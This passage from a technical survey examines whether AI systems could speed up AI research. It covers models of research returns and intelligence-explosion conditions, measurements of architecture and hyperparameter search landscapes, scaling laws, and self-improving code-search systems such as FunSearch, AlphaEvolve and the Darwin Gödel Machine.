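The models so far leave out skill in choosing what to test. In Luuk's model, described earlier, an agent picks the best available idea with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. Its simulation uses NK landscapes with 100 yes-or-no features. There are as many as nine useless ideas for every real one, and some features become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. Each test takes a fixed time and reveals whether switching one feature raises the score. Luuk simulated five skill levels in six scenarios, 100 times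 each.

An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ finished 1.8 times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$ when both already knew 70 per cent of the features and there were no useless ideas. With three useless ideas for every real one, it was 7.5 times as fast. The more skilled agent took about the same time in both cases, 12.2 and 13.1 units, while the less skilled agent's time rose from 22 to 98. Skill mattered more in the second case because the less skilled agent wasted more tests. The highest ratio, 8.9, came from a scenario with slow physical experiments and nine useless ideas for every real one.

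All these ratios are below the cap of 9 described earlier, which is the ratio of the two agents' skill levels, $\beta_{\text{high}}/\beta_{\text{low}}$. Against agents with $\beta = 0.009$ and $\beta = 0.0009$, the cap rises to 100 and 1,000, and the largest speed-ups Luuk observed were 55 and 82. The second is far below its cap because even an agent that picks blindly sometimes finds a productive idea. If 1 per cent of ideas are productive, an agent with $\beta = 0.9$ can be at most about 90 times as fast as one that picks blindly.

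The cap also assumes that each test takes both agents the same amount of time. If the better agent were nine times as good at choosing tests and could also run each one in a hundredth of the time, it would be 900 times as fast. Luuk calls the assumption of a fixed test time "the model's strongest structural commitment" and argues that researchers must first spend time validating any new experimental method. But they have to validate each method only once, and Luuk grants that later tests could then be much faster.

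Delays that skill can't shorten have the opposite effect. When Luuk added compulsory approval delays to the digital scenario, the skilled agent took 4.9 times as long as before and the weaker one only 1.6 times as long. The skilled agent had been wasting so little time that the delays made up most of its new total.

Luuk also argues that more informative tests would help only by a constant factor, which the cap already covers, but the earlier results on query complexity suggest otherwise. In the simulation, even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests in the slow physical scenario, because it could change only one feature at a time. A searcher that knew which features were good and was free to combine them could submit them all in a single test.

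The simulated agents do not improve themselves. Luuk says the model captures recursive self-improvement in miniature, because some discoveries make many others testable. But no discovery raises $\beta$ or reduces the resources needed for a test, so an agent searches no better at the end of a run than at the start.

Even so, part of the cap would apply to an AI that did get better at searching. If today's researchers succeed on one test in ten, choosing tests better can make progress at most ten times as fast, however many times the AI rewrites itself. Any further speed-up has to come from tests that use fewer resources or give more information, or from larger gains from each success.

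### The condition for acceleration

Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do on given hardware, and let $r$ be the returns to research, the number of times $A$ doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To double $A$ once, total effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Suppose that AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that doubling $A$ also doubles the effort per week. Once returns have settled at $r$, each doubling then takes

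$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r = 2$, the factor is 0.71 and progress accelerates. If $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If $r = \tfrac12$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress on fixed hardware therefore accelerates only if $r$ is greater than 1.

Among the earlier models, an $N^2$ problem has $r = \tfrac12$. Kortum's search has $r = 1/\alpha$, so it accelerates only if $\alpha$ is below 1, which would mean that exceptional designs are so common and so good that average quality is infinite. The model with interacting parts has $r = 1/d$, which is never above 1. With a thin tail, $r$ falls towards zero. Blind search therefore almost never has $r$ above 1, and an AI has to exploit some structure to accelerate its own progress.

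Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas. When the number of AI researchers is proportional to efficiency and compute is constant, it becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{1+\lambda-\phi}.$$

Here $\phi$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much useful work additional researchers contribute. If researchers duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\phi$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same condition as before, because $r$ is then $1/\phi$. If $\lambda$ is one half, $\phi$ must be below one half for growth to accelerate. An estimate of $r$ that compares efficiency with total research input already accounts for this duplication, because $r$ is then $\lambda/\phi$.

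For a search by testing, the rate of useful tests matters more than the number of researchers. If better software proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, $\lambda$ can be close to 1. But if a useful test always takes the same amount of compute, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware doesn't increase the rate of testing. The total number of tests then grows linearly, and $A$ grows as $t^r$. The percentage growth rate of $A$ is $r/t$, which falls over time however large $r$ is.

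### Where a query lower bound enters

Let $Q(A)$ be the smallest total number of tests any searcher needs to reach efficiency $A$. Suppose reaching $2A$ always takes at least twice as many tests as reaching $A$, and the number of tests per week rises no faster than $A$. Then efficiency can't grow faster than exponentially in the long run. A query lower bound of this kind would therefore cap $r$ at 1. Progress could still speed up for a while, for example if the AI had begun with a wasteful method and switched to a better one.

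A weaker bound leaves room for acceleration. Suppose a design has 40 separate choices and getting each one right makes the AI 10 per cent more efficient. Its efficiency then doubles about every seven tests, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. If the first test takes a week, all 40 take about 11 weeks, and the AI ends up 45 times as efficient. Progress then stops because no choices remain. To keep accelerating, the AI would need a continuing supply of improvements that are about as easy to find as the earlier ones.

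Using $Q$ in this way requires a bound for a class of landscapes that includes real AI design, and nobody has proved one. Researchers instead estimate $r$ from past progress.

### Why the curve does not reach infinity

When growth is faster than exponential, these equations often predict infinite capability at a finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, state the condition for a capability $I$ that grows at a rate of at least $aI^p$. If $p$ is greater than 1, it becomes infinite no later than

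$$\frac{I(0)^{1-p}}{a(p-1)}.$$

In the model with returns $r$, the exponent $p$ is $2 - 1/r$. If efficiency initially grows at 100 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after two years when $r = 2$ and after six when $r = 1.2$. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to literally become infinite, since it would reach some limit first.

One such limit is the time from one AI to the next, which Ord calls the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date. In a search by testing, the minimum might be the length of the shortest useful training run.

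Suppose the first generation takes 28 days, and each later one is 10 per cent more efficient than the last and takes 10 per cent less time. With no minimum time per generation, infinitely many generations would be complete by day 280. If no generation can take less than a day, the AI reaches that limit around day 270, when it is about 21 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, its efficiency doubles roughly every week until something else stops it. The minimum therefore rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time, but still allows extremely fast progress. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

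Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out unlimited growth, because such growth depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached. In the example with 40 separate choices, an observer who measured returns during the first 30 tests would see rapid acceleration and no sign that it was about to end.

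## Measurements of how AI design landscapes are shaped

To find out which kind of landscape AI design resembles, researchers have trained many designs and compared their scores. They have mostly varied a neural network's architecture, meaning how its layers connect, and its training settings, such as the learning rate. In the spaces they have mapped, similar designs usually get similar scores, and simple search methods often find a design close to the best in tens or hundreds of tests. But people built those spaces around designs that already worked, and the best design in them is often only slightly better than a typical one.

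### Tables of trained architectures

For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every architecture in a space of about 423,000 on CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a network sorts small photographs into ten classes. Each network repeats one small module, called a cell, and the designs differ only in that cell. A cell has at most five operations of three kinds and at most nine connections. They trained each architecture three times at each of four training lengths, which took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Anyone can now look up the answer to a query in this space, so researchers can run a search method hundreds of times and see how close it comes to the best design.

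Most of the architectures classify more than 90 per cent of the test images correctly. The best reaches 94.32 per cent, and eleven others are too close to distinguish from it. Random search without repeats therefore takes fewer than two tests on average to find an architecture above 90 per cent, but about 32,500 to find one of these twelve.

Architectures that differ by a few changes tend to have similar accuracy, but the similarity disappears at about six changes. An evolutionary method that tests small variations of its better designs overtook random search after about 25 tests and reached random search's final accuracy about five times as fast.

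Other researchers have since built tables for other tasks. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) lists one with about 14,000 architectures for language and one with about 8,000 for speech recognition. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) describes another that scores 4,096 cells on seven vision tasks.

### Why hill climbing and random search both do well

A smaller table, NAS-Bench-201, covers cells with six connections and five possible operations on each, which makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) started a hill climb from every design on each of three sets of CIFAR-10 scores, one of which they generated at random for comparison.

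| Scores used | Local optima | Starting designs that lead to the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| A single training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

Each design has 24 neighbours, so if neighbours' scores were unrelated, about one design in 25 should be a local optimum. That would be 625 in all, close to the 616 in the table. The real landscape has about one-thirtieth as many. A climb on the averaged scores takes between five and six steps, and it takes about two climbs on average to reach the best design. This requires fewer than 300 tests, compared with about 7,800 when testing the designs in random order. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) counts only 6,466 distinct networks among the 15,625 designs, so some neighbours may be the same network written in two ways, which would make the landscape look smoother than it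 is.

Noise makes the search much harder. The performance gaps between many good designs are smaller than the gap between two training runs of the same design, so testing each design only once creates false peaks. White and colleagues concluded that making training more consistent is as worthwhile as inventing better search methods. With little noise and a budget of 300 tests, hill climbing beat every method they compared it with on NAS-Bench-101, including evolution and Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next test. With the usual noise, hill climbing did about as well as Bayesian optimisation.

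They got similar results on DARTS, a space of about $10^{18}$ architectures. Nobody can train that many networks, so the scores come from a statistical model fitted to about 60,000 trained ones, which may smooth over real irregularities. White's company's post on the work, *local search is state of the art for neural architecture search benchmarks* (2020), cautioned that the existing benchmarks may be too small or too simple to compare search methods well.

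Random search also did surprisingly well. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) combined it with a rule for stopping unpromising training runs early. It reached an error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading specialised method, though the DARTS method did better. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with the average of a few architectures drawn at random from the same search spaces. Few of the methods were much better than that average, and some were worse. When they trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, all scored between 96.18 and 97.56 per cent.

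These findings are compatible because a space can have both many good designs, which help random search, and neighbours with similar scores, which help hill climbing. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) found that the similarity between neighbours' scores varies from one table to another and strongly affects evolutionary search but not random search. Of the tables compared, NAS-Bench-101 had the least similarity between neighbours.

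Local search outperforms random search more clearly when the designs people want are rare. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues, 2020) looked for networks that were accurate and needed little computation to run. Its search space has 14 positions with three options each, including leaving the position empty. The networks that need the least computation leave most positions empty, and a random draw has a 1 in 4.8 million chance of leaving all 14 empty. The local search goes through the positions once in random order and keeps the best option at each, so one pass takes 29 tests. It clearly beat random search in this space, but the difference was negligible on NAS-Bench-101.

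### The shape of training-setting landscapes

Training usually involves two to ten settings, and a few of them tend to matter much more than the rest. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio used this to explain why random search often beats a grid. If there are two settings and only one matters, nine tests on a three-by-three grid try only three values of the important setting, while nine random tests try nine.

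In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos (2022) tested whether such landscapes have a single local minimum. They checked whether every other combination of settings could be reached from the best one by small steps that never lowered the loss, allowing for measurement error. The landscapes met this condition or came very close. None was convex as a whole, but most were convex along a single setting when the others were held at their best values. Most settings interacted only weakly, especially near the best combinations.

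They then tuned each setting once, in random order, as if the landscape were separable. In every full landscape they studied, the result was statistically tied with the best combination in the table. Because the test allowed for measurement error, it could have missed small dips, but a searcher would also have trouble detecting them.

In *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, Huang and Li (2023) mapped about 1,500 landscapes. These included more than 11 million hyperparameter combinations for decision trees, image networks and other models on 63 datasets. Most of the landscapes were fairly smooth, with the good combinations clustered on a plateau.

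Other parts of these landscapes are extremely irregular. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein studied the border between settings with which training succeeds and settings with which the loss blows up. He magnified the border more than ten billion times and kept finding new detail. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), his network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the border's fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve crinkled enough to fill an area has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* also reports finding fractal-like borders in transformers, the type of network used for most language models.

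Such borders don't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced them by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss. They appeared once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

Testing one design near a fractal border gives almost no information about neighbouring designs. This matters less if good settings fill a large regular area elsewhere. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) found such an area in each of three cases: a language model with 33 million parameters, a text classifier and an image classifier. The researchers trained 1,024 models with random settings in each case. Around the best settings, the loss was roughly bowl-shaped, with bell-curve noise. Between 34 and 57 per cent of the random settings fell in this region. In the image classifier,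 the worst settings behaved less regularly, and their scores varied more when training was repeated.

The bowl shape determines how fast random search improves. The loss rises with the square of the distance from the best settings, so the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without noise, the chance that a random test lands inside it is proportional to

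$$\varepsilon^{\gamma/2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective number of settings, meaning the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. Halving the distance to the best loss therefore takes $2^{\gamma/2}$ times as many tests. If six settings all matter, that is 8 times as many, while the worst-case bound for a landscape with only a limited slope is 64 times as many. If just one direction matters, it is 1.4 times.

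### Rules for large language models

Larger language models were easier to tune in *Small-Scale Experiments*, for which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. So a random search would need about 13 tests on average to get that close with the smaller model and fewer than 4 with the larger one. The effective number of settings fell to about one as the models grew. This trend helps developers because each test of a large model is so expensive, but it may not continue unchanged, since many of today's models are thousands of times larger than these.

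Developers also fit formulas for the best settings. *Predictable Scale* (2025) varied the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each weight update) for models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss was convex in both settings, with a flat area around the best values. The best batch size rose with the amount of training data but depended very little on model size.

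Theory can supply some of these rules without tests. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives the known rule that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size means doubling the learning rate. This holds when momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over to the next, stays fixed. If developers tune learning rate, batch size and momentum together, many combinations are nearly as good as the best.

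The fitted formulas for the best learning rate still disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, bases its formula on models with about 5 and 10 billion parameters. For a batch of 33 million tokens (words or pieces of words), it predicts a best learning rate of 0.00051. Another developer's formula gives about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different training schedule. The AliceAI formula also depends strongly on which text the developers use to measure the loss and on the form of equation they fit. A learning rate that is 60 per cent too high may raise the loss only slightly if the loss changes little near the best value, so these formulas are useful for narrowing a search even when their exact predictions are wrong.

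### Replacing an expensive test with a cheap one

A scaling law predicts the loss of a large model from the results of small ones. The usual form is

$$L(p,d) = E + \frac{a}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{d^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ is the amount of training data. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A developer trains many small models, fits the five constants and calculates the loss of a large model without training it. To compare two designs, the developer fits a separate law to each.

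Training smaller models can take far less compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

A second technique, called μTransfer, carries the settings themselves from small models to large ones. In a wider layer, each output sums contributions from more weights, so changing every weight by the same amount has a larger total effect. The best learning rate for a narrow model can therefore be too high for a wide one. Greg Yang and colleagues found in 2021 how to rescale the initial weights and learning rates so that the best values stay the same at every width. A developer can then tune a narrow model and use its settings for the wide one.

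But testing a design reliably on small models requires a search over their settings. In the 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, small models were so sensitive to their settings that a scaling law appeared only after extensive tuning. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size produced no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. Even so, 256 runs of the smallest model took only 1/256 as much compute as one run with a billion parameters.

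One study tested its method on the old question of where transformers should apply normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The original design normalises after each block's input has been added back to its output, while a later design, called pre-norm, normalises before each block does its work. The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The study reached the same answer with 1,535 small training runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. However, the researchers knew the accepted answer beforehand, and interpreting their results took some judgement. The fitted laws predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead if both designs shared one value of $E$, but that the original design would win at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own value.

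### When small tests mislead

The two most influential studies of scaling laws for language models disagreed about how developers should use additional compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues recount that developers who followed the first result trained large models on too little data. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and tune training settings, which distort results most in small models.

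Rankings of architectures can also change with size. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures at two depths, some moved by as many as 18 places. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, so about 77 per cent of pairs kept their order. Noise alone could account for most of the reshuffling, because the architectures were so similar in quality. Training 32 architectures twice at the same depth with different random seeds gave a correlation of only 0.48.

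On NAS-Bench-101, rankings of designs after short training agreed poorly with rankings after full training. Ying and colleagues think this is why Hyperband, a method that trains most designs only briefly, did not speed up the search there as it usually does.

Small errors also grow when developers extrapolate far beyond their data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed well near the data but gave very different values of $E$, which dominates the prediction for very large models. Developers who compare two designs far beyond the tested sizes are therefore mostly comparing poor estimates.

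Tests that use little compute are least reliable for changes to the training data. Two models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, so a developer who changes only the architecture can judge the change by the model's loss. If the data differ, models with the same loss may have different abilities, and the developer has to predict performance on actual tasks. In an earlier study cited by Lourie and colleagues, as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale. They expect research on training data to need different techniques.

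### Whether people chose easy spaces

All of this evidence comes from spaces that people selected. Ying and colleagues made sure theirs contained cells resembling two successful human designs, ResNet and Inception, and chose training settings that suited a random sample of its architectures. Huang and Li say their spaces focus on the more promising regions and are not meant to cover every feasible setting. The smoothness they found may therefore be weak evidence about ideas nobody has tried.

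People's selection of the search space easily explains why random designs do so well. Yang and colleagues built a version of the DARTS search space with operations they expected to be worse, and the typical accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. They concluded that most of the performance probably came from the overall structure, which people had designed by hand and the search could not change.

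It is harder to explain the similarity between neighbours by people's choice of a promising region, because such a region could be just as rugged as any other. Shuffling the scores in NAS-Bench-201 among its designs would leave the average and the best score unchanged but increase the number of local optima from 21 to about 625. However, people also choose how to describe the designs, and this affects which ones count as neighbours. For example, researchers usually vary the learning rate by a factor instead of a fixed amount, because they have learned that the loss responds more evenly that way. An AI exploring an unfamiliar kind of design would have to find a good description first.

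People may also have selected for smoothness directly, since they tend to abandon designs that are hard to tune. For example, the field largely gave up the original placement of normalisation in transformers. Lourie and colleagues found that the regular region around its best settings was smaller than for pre-norm, and that many settings gave a similar mediocre result. It was harder to tune, but random search still found good settings, so its landscape was nothing like a needle function. Pushak and Hoos also cite a study of image networks in which changes to the training procedure had the smoothest effects and changes to the network's layout had the most rugged. One abandoned design and one comparison are limited evidence, but both suggest that landscapes become rougher away from the choices people usually tune.

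An AI that starts from today's best models could still find its first improvements in the mapped regions, but the gains there may be small. The best of the 423,000 architectures in the NAS-Bench-101 table makes 17 per cent fewer errors than the ResNet-like cell, which people designed without the table. In the DARTS space, the best of 214 random architectures beat the average by about half a percentage point, while better training techniques added more than three points to the same kind of network. A search over architectures alone could not have found those techniques, and nobody has a comparable table of training techniques.

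## Experiments in which AI systems search for better AI

People listed the options in the mapped search spaces before testing them. A language model can search more widely because it can write new code and propose changes that nobody listed. Since 2023, researchers have run many trials in which a model proposes changes to software and a program scores them. Some searches found valuable improvements within tens or thousands of tests. But simpler methods with the same budget often did nearly as well, and people had usually put a lot of work into the problem before the search began.

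### The propose-and-test loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. It needs a working program to start from, which may be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from its records, usually favouring high scores.
2. It shows that program to a language model, often with a few others and their scores, and asks for a better version.
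3. It runs the new version and scores it.
4. It stores the new program with its score.

Each pass uses one query. In the basic version, the language model's weights never change, so everything the searcher learns during a run is in the stored programs. Researchers call this method evolutionary search because programs with high scores leave more descendants.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a system called FunSearch to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, no three of which lie on a line, in a grid with three positions along each axis. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. FunSearch looked for a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program then added them to the set in that order,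 skipping any that would complete a line.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, after its language model had written on the order of a million programs. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, so ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding a set that large. Packing items into as few bins as possible as they arrive was an easier problem, and every run beat the standard rules. The best rule also worked on larger problems of the same kind. With 100,000 items, it used 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for a common rule called best fit.

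Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this works because good solutions to structured problems tend to have short programs. One of their constructions contains more than 200,000 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it. This is a stronger assumption than the simple landscape of Everitt and colleagues, because a simple landscape can still have a single good design that could be anywhere. If the best designs have short descriptions, a searcher can skip the designs that don't, which are nearly all of them.

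*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The system rewrites programs of up to hundreds of lines instead of 10 to 20. It needs thousands of proposals instead of millions, so each test can use about 100 hours of computing. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent. Better language models improved its results, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones.

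AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made one component 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Google Cloud adds that a better scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they are tiny as recursive self-improvement, since halving the training time would take 69 successive gains of 1 per cent.

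### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proofs of the theoretical Gödel machine with tests of each rewrite. The system improves a coding agent, a language model plus the tools and instructions that let it edit software. The model stays fixed while the agent rewrites the code around it. This rewriting is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

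One run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, with two in progress at a time. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. To save computation, each agent first tried 10 tasks, and only promising agents were tested on more. The strongest SWE-bench agents tried 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain a 30-point gain.

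To compare the self-rewritten searcher with the original, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent wrote every new agent, so later edits could not benefit from earlier improvements. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the self-rewriting version kept improving over the 80 iterations. This is good evidence that rewriting a searcher can help it find better agents with the same number of tests. It doesn't conflict with the lower bounds, which allow any amount of improvement in a searcher that starts far from optimal. The first agent was deliberately simple, and the best one roughly matched a good open-source agent that people had designed.

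In a second comparison, the system kept only its latest agent instead of an archive. It did worse, because one bad rewrite damaged the agent that had to make the next. Twice, the line leading to the best agent passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent and that a strict hill climber would have discarded.

The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the first agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

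The rule for choosing which agent to modify stayed fixed, but later systems have changed it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This is an attempt at the kind of score that made search fast in Wang's 2018 model, where the score measures how close a program is to much better ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent as systems that can also edit their own procedure for making edits.

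### Loops that run training experiments

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its language model, although a better model would be a larger gain. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model of about 50 million parameters, runs it for a few minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, mentioned earlier for its hybrid method, tested nine search methods on this task, running each three times with 24 hours of training time per run. Each experiment lasted five minutes, and the starting loss was about 0.991. The table gives averages for five of the methods.

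| Searcher | Experiments | Share that ran out of memory | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B choosing 14 settings | 289 | 1% | 0.9904 |
| Random choice of 14 settings | 568 | 56% | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 302 | 5% | 0.9770 |
| TPE choosing 14 settings | 317 | 11% | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of Claude Opus 4.6 and CMA-ES | 340 | 17% | 0.9739 |

Random search ran more experiments than Claude Opus 4.6 only because over half of its experiments crashed immediately. It completed about 250 and Claude completed about 290, yet Claude lowered the loss nearly four times as much. TPE, a statistical method from 2011 that has no built-in knowledge of neural networks, did as well as Claude by learning from its own results. Both can beat chance only because the search landscape has structure, and this structure was simple enough for TPE to find.

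No method improved meaningfully after about 300 experiments. The ranking of the methods may change, since the code-editing agent's best loss fell from 0.9910 with a very small language model to 0.9814 with a medium one and 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could also change any part of the training program, while TPE could only adjust 14 settings. No published trial seems to have compared a language model's changes to training code with random changes to the same code, using the same number of training runs for each.

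A search can also get prior knowledge from its starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that a language model seemed to need very few tests to tune settings for tabular data, mostly because it started from a good default configuration. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points. A standard search method starting from the same default caught up within a few tests and then overtook it.

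More ambitious loops appeared in 2026. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved three public training recipes without human intervention during the search, partly by applying known techniques. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language model made progress using the record of its own experiments, without a statistical model to guide it, and its search went beyond nearby settings.

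In *Athanor* (October 2026), agents start with a base model and run long series of experiments on post-training, the process that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Its designers think that as agents get more intelligent, the bottleneck moves from coming up with plausible ideas to testing them. Athanor therefore runs several experiments at once and sends each result to the agent as soon as it is available.

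Two other projects try to replace real tests. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains an agent on stored results of small experiments so that it can choose settings for expensive ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains models on predicted outcomes, which requires fewer real experiments. The models can then practise much more, but they also learn the predictor's errors.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

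When an evolutionary search finds a good program, the language model might have written an equally good one without the evolutionary loop. Researchers can test this by asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best, but few do. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) reports that Yang and Shi examined 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking and found that none had been compared with a random search given an equal budget.

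*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A slightly more complex method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six.

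In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks with thousands of independent programs for each task. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent program, because its prompt contains earlier code. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution won by 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

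Comparing methods at equal token counts makes sense when running a program takes almost no computation. If each test is a training run, the tests use most of the computation, and a fair comparison gives each method the same number of tests. On that basis, evolution beat independent sampling by 31 to 33 per cent on the Heilbronn problem and by at most 6 per cent on the others. A longer comparison might have produced larger margins, because evolution was still improving at the end while independent sampling had nearly stopped.

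The benefit of learning from earlier answers therefore depends heavily on the problem, as the theory predicts. Oved and colleagues explain the Heilbronn result by a long series of improvements, in which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found another such case in mobile network control. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first few programs.

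Both sides of these comparisons use a language model, so they don't show how much better the model's proposals are than random edits. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) compares a model's edits with those of a classical method that replaces random pieces of a program. But the experiment makes chains of edits without selecting for higher scores, so it compares how varied the edits are, not how many tests each method needs to find an improvement.

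In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents used their tests in 121 runs of 100 steps each, on mathematical and programming problems. The path from the first program to the best one was typically only four to six edits long, and most of the other steps went into dead-end branches. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This suggests that these systems could have used their tests much more efficiently.

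Many of the later gains in evolutionary searches on mathematical problems came from tuning constants in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure and tuned their constants, using 24 tests per program. For 13 of 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best result of the full run. An evolutionary search could therefore leave the tuning to a standard algorithm and use its tests to look for new structures.

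More informative tests also help. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes a method that shows the model which part of a program changed which measurement, instead of only a total score. On 10 of 12 datasets, this method reached a rival's final score after a median of 31 steps instead of 100.

### Long runs or many short ones

The same budget can be used for one long run or many short ones in parallel. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 40 runs of 200 steps for each system and task. They calculated the expected best score for every combination of run length and number of runs.

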